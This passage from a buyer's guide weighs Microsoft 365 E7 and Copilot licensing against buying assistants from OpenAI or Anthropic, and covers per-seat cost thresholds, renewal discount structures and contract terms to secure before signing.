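Microsoft wants customers to go further, and in May it told its partners to lead them "from AI pilots to company-wide Frontier Transformation". In July it said that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office workers had grown by nearly 75 per cent in a quarter, and that EY had bought E7 for its 400,000 employees. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after the trial, in a deal worth roughly £120 million according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. Each NHS trust gets licences in proportion to its headcount, according to Quartz (2026), so two trusts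 of the same size may get the same number even if one has far more office work.

A serious argument for wide deployment is that a team can't redesign its meetings or handovers around Copilot if only a few members have it. Dillon and colleagues found that workers at firms where more people used Copilot relied on it more in Teams, which suggests that some features are more useful when colleagues have them too. The median participant in their study had only one close colleague with a licence, which might explain why meetings didn't change. However, people with more licensed colleagues showed much the same results as everyone else. The researchers concluded that bigger changes need time and an effort by the whole organisation, which extra licences don't provide.

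Miller's advice is the safer starting point for E7, because a company can add seats after a good trial more easily than it can remove them after a bad one. But the evidence supports expanding Copilot itself faster than his advice on E7 might suggest, provided the company expands team by team and tracks who keeps using it.

### Keeping E5 and buying from OpenAI or Anthropic

A company can also keep E5 and buy an assistant directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. At Microsoft's current list prices, the seat price to beat depends on what the assistant would replace:

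| What the company would otherwise buy | The outside assistant is cheaper below |
|---|---|
| E7, without using Agent 365 or the Entra Suite | $39 |
| E7, while still needing Agent 365 | $24 |
| Copilot added to E5 | $30 |

The company should get written quotes for both options, based on the same number of users and contract length, and include expected usage charges in each. Heavy use can cancel out the savings from a lower seat price.

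Direct purchase suits employees who do much of their work outside Microsoft's applications. It also means Microsoft doesn't choose which models are available. Employees who work mostly in Outlook, Excel and SharePoint would lose Work IQ and some of the built-in editing, and the company would have to review another supplier's security and data terms. If the model is the same, answer quality is a weak reason to choose either route, since Claude did as well inside Copilot as directly from Anthropic in SEI's spreadsheet test. The simplest way to decide is to give the outside assistant to a few more teams in the same trial.

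### The renewal offer

Most large companies will negotiate E7 when their Enterprise Agreement comes up for renewal. Microsoft has been telling customers that the newer Microsoft Customer Agreement will replace that agreement, but Kelley reported in October that the renewal is "still the main event" for some mid-size and large companies. Because this year's sales quotas reward moves to E5, E7 and Copilot, salespeople will probably steer buyers towards those products whatever the buyers' records show.

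Kelley describes a typical offer with three options. A company on E3 can renew at full price, move to E5 with a 40 per cent discount in the first year, or move to E7 with 65 per cent off. At the list prices of May 2026, these came to $36, $34.20 and $34.65 per user, so E7 initially cost less than E3 and only 45 cents more than E5. The discounts then shrink to nothing over five years, after which the company pays the full $99 for E7.

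Kelley says Microsoft offers companies already on E5 no discount on E5 but a large one on E7. The company with 5,000 employees might get 39 per cent off E7 in the first year. E7 for everyone would then cost about $302,000 a month, compared with $330,000 for E5 with 1,000 Copilot seats. But if the discount shrank to zero in equal steps over five years, E7 would cost about $4.1 million more over that period than E5 and the Copilot seats at today's list prices.

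Kelley claims that Microsoft uses this approach in every enterprise renewal this financial year. That is hard to check from outside, and his firm sells help with these negotiations. The arithmetic is still useful, and a buyer can protect itself by asking for the price in every year of the contract and refusing to compare a discounted E7 with an undiscounted renewal. Kelley suggests starting from the price the company pays at the end of its current contract, plus a reasonable increase.

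Microsoft may also propose a move to E7 before the renewal, which it calls a step-up. Shelton warns that a step-up looks like routine paperwork but sets Microsoft's starting price for the next renewal. He says Microsoft's salespeople often pitch it directly to senior executives, so IT and purchasing staff should brief the executives first. They should also negotiate the company's Azure spending, support contract and server licences at the same time, because committing to E7 gives the company more bargaining power over all of them.

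The number of seats deserves as much attention as the discount. A one-year or three-year subscription generally fixes the minimum number until the term ends, while the rules under an Enterprise Agreement depend on the type of contract. Moving 500 too many people from E5 to E7 for three years would cost an extra $702,000 at list price. Directions on Microsoft explains that an Enterprise Agreement has traditionally required customers to license at least one main product for nearly everyone. The buyer should confirm that a mix of E5 and E7 meets this requirement, rather than buy E7 for the whole company to satisfy it.

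Before signing, the company should get these points in writing:

- when it can reduce its E7 seats or move people back to E5, and by how many;
- the price per seat in each year, and a limit on the increase at the next renewal;
- who needs an Agent 365 licence, with a definition that Microsoft can't widen during the term;
- which features the seat price covers, and what happens if Microsoft starts charging for one of them by usage;
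- how the extra spending affects Microsoft's Unified Support contract, whose price depends on what the customer spends.

The definition of who needs a licence matters most to a company that starts small, since Miller expects Microsoft to press for company-wide licensing eventually. Kelley considers the limit at the next renewal more important, because the company may have dropped alternative suppliers by then. If Microsoft refuses a limit, he advises raising the refusal with senior management before anyone signs.
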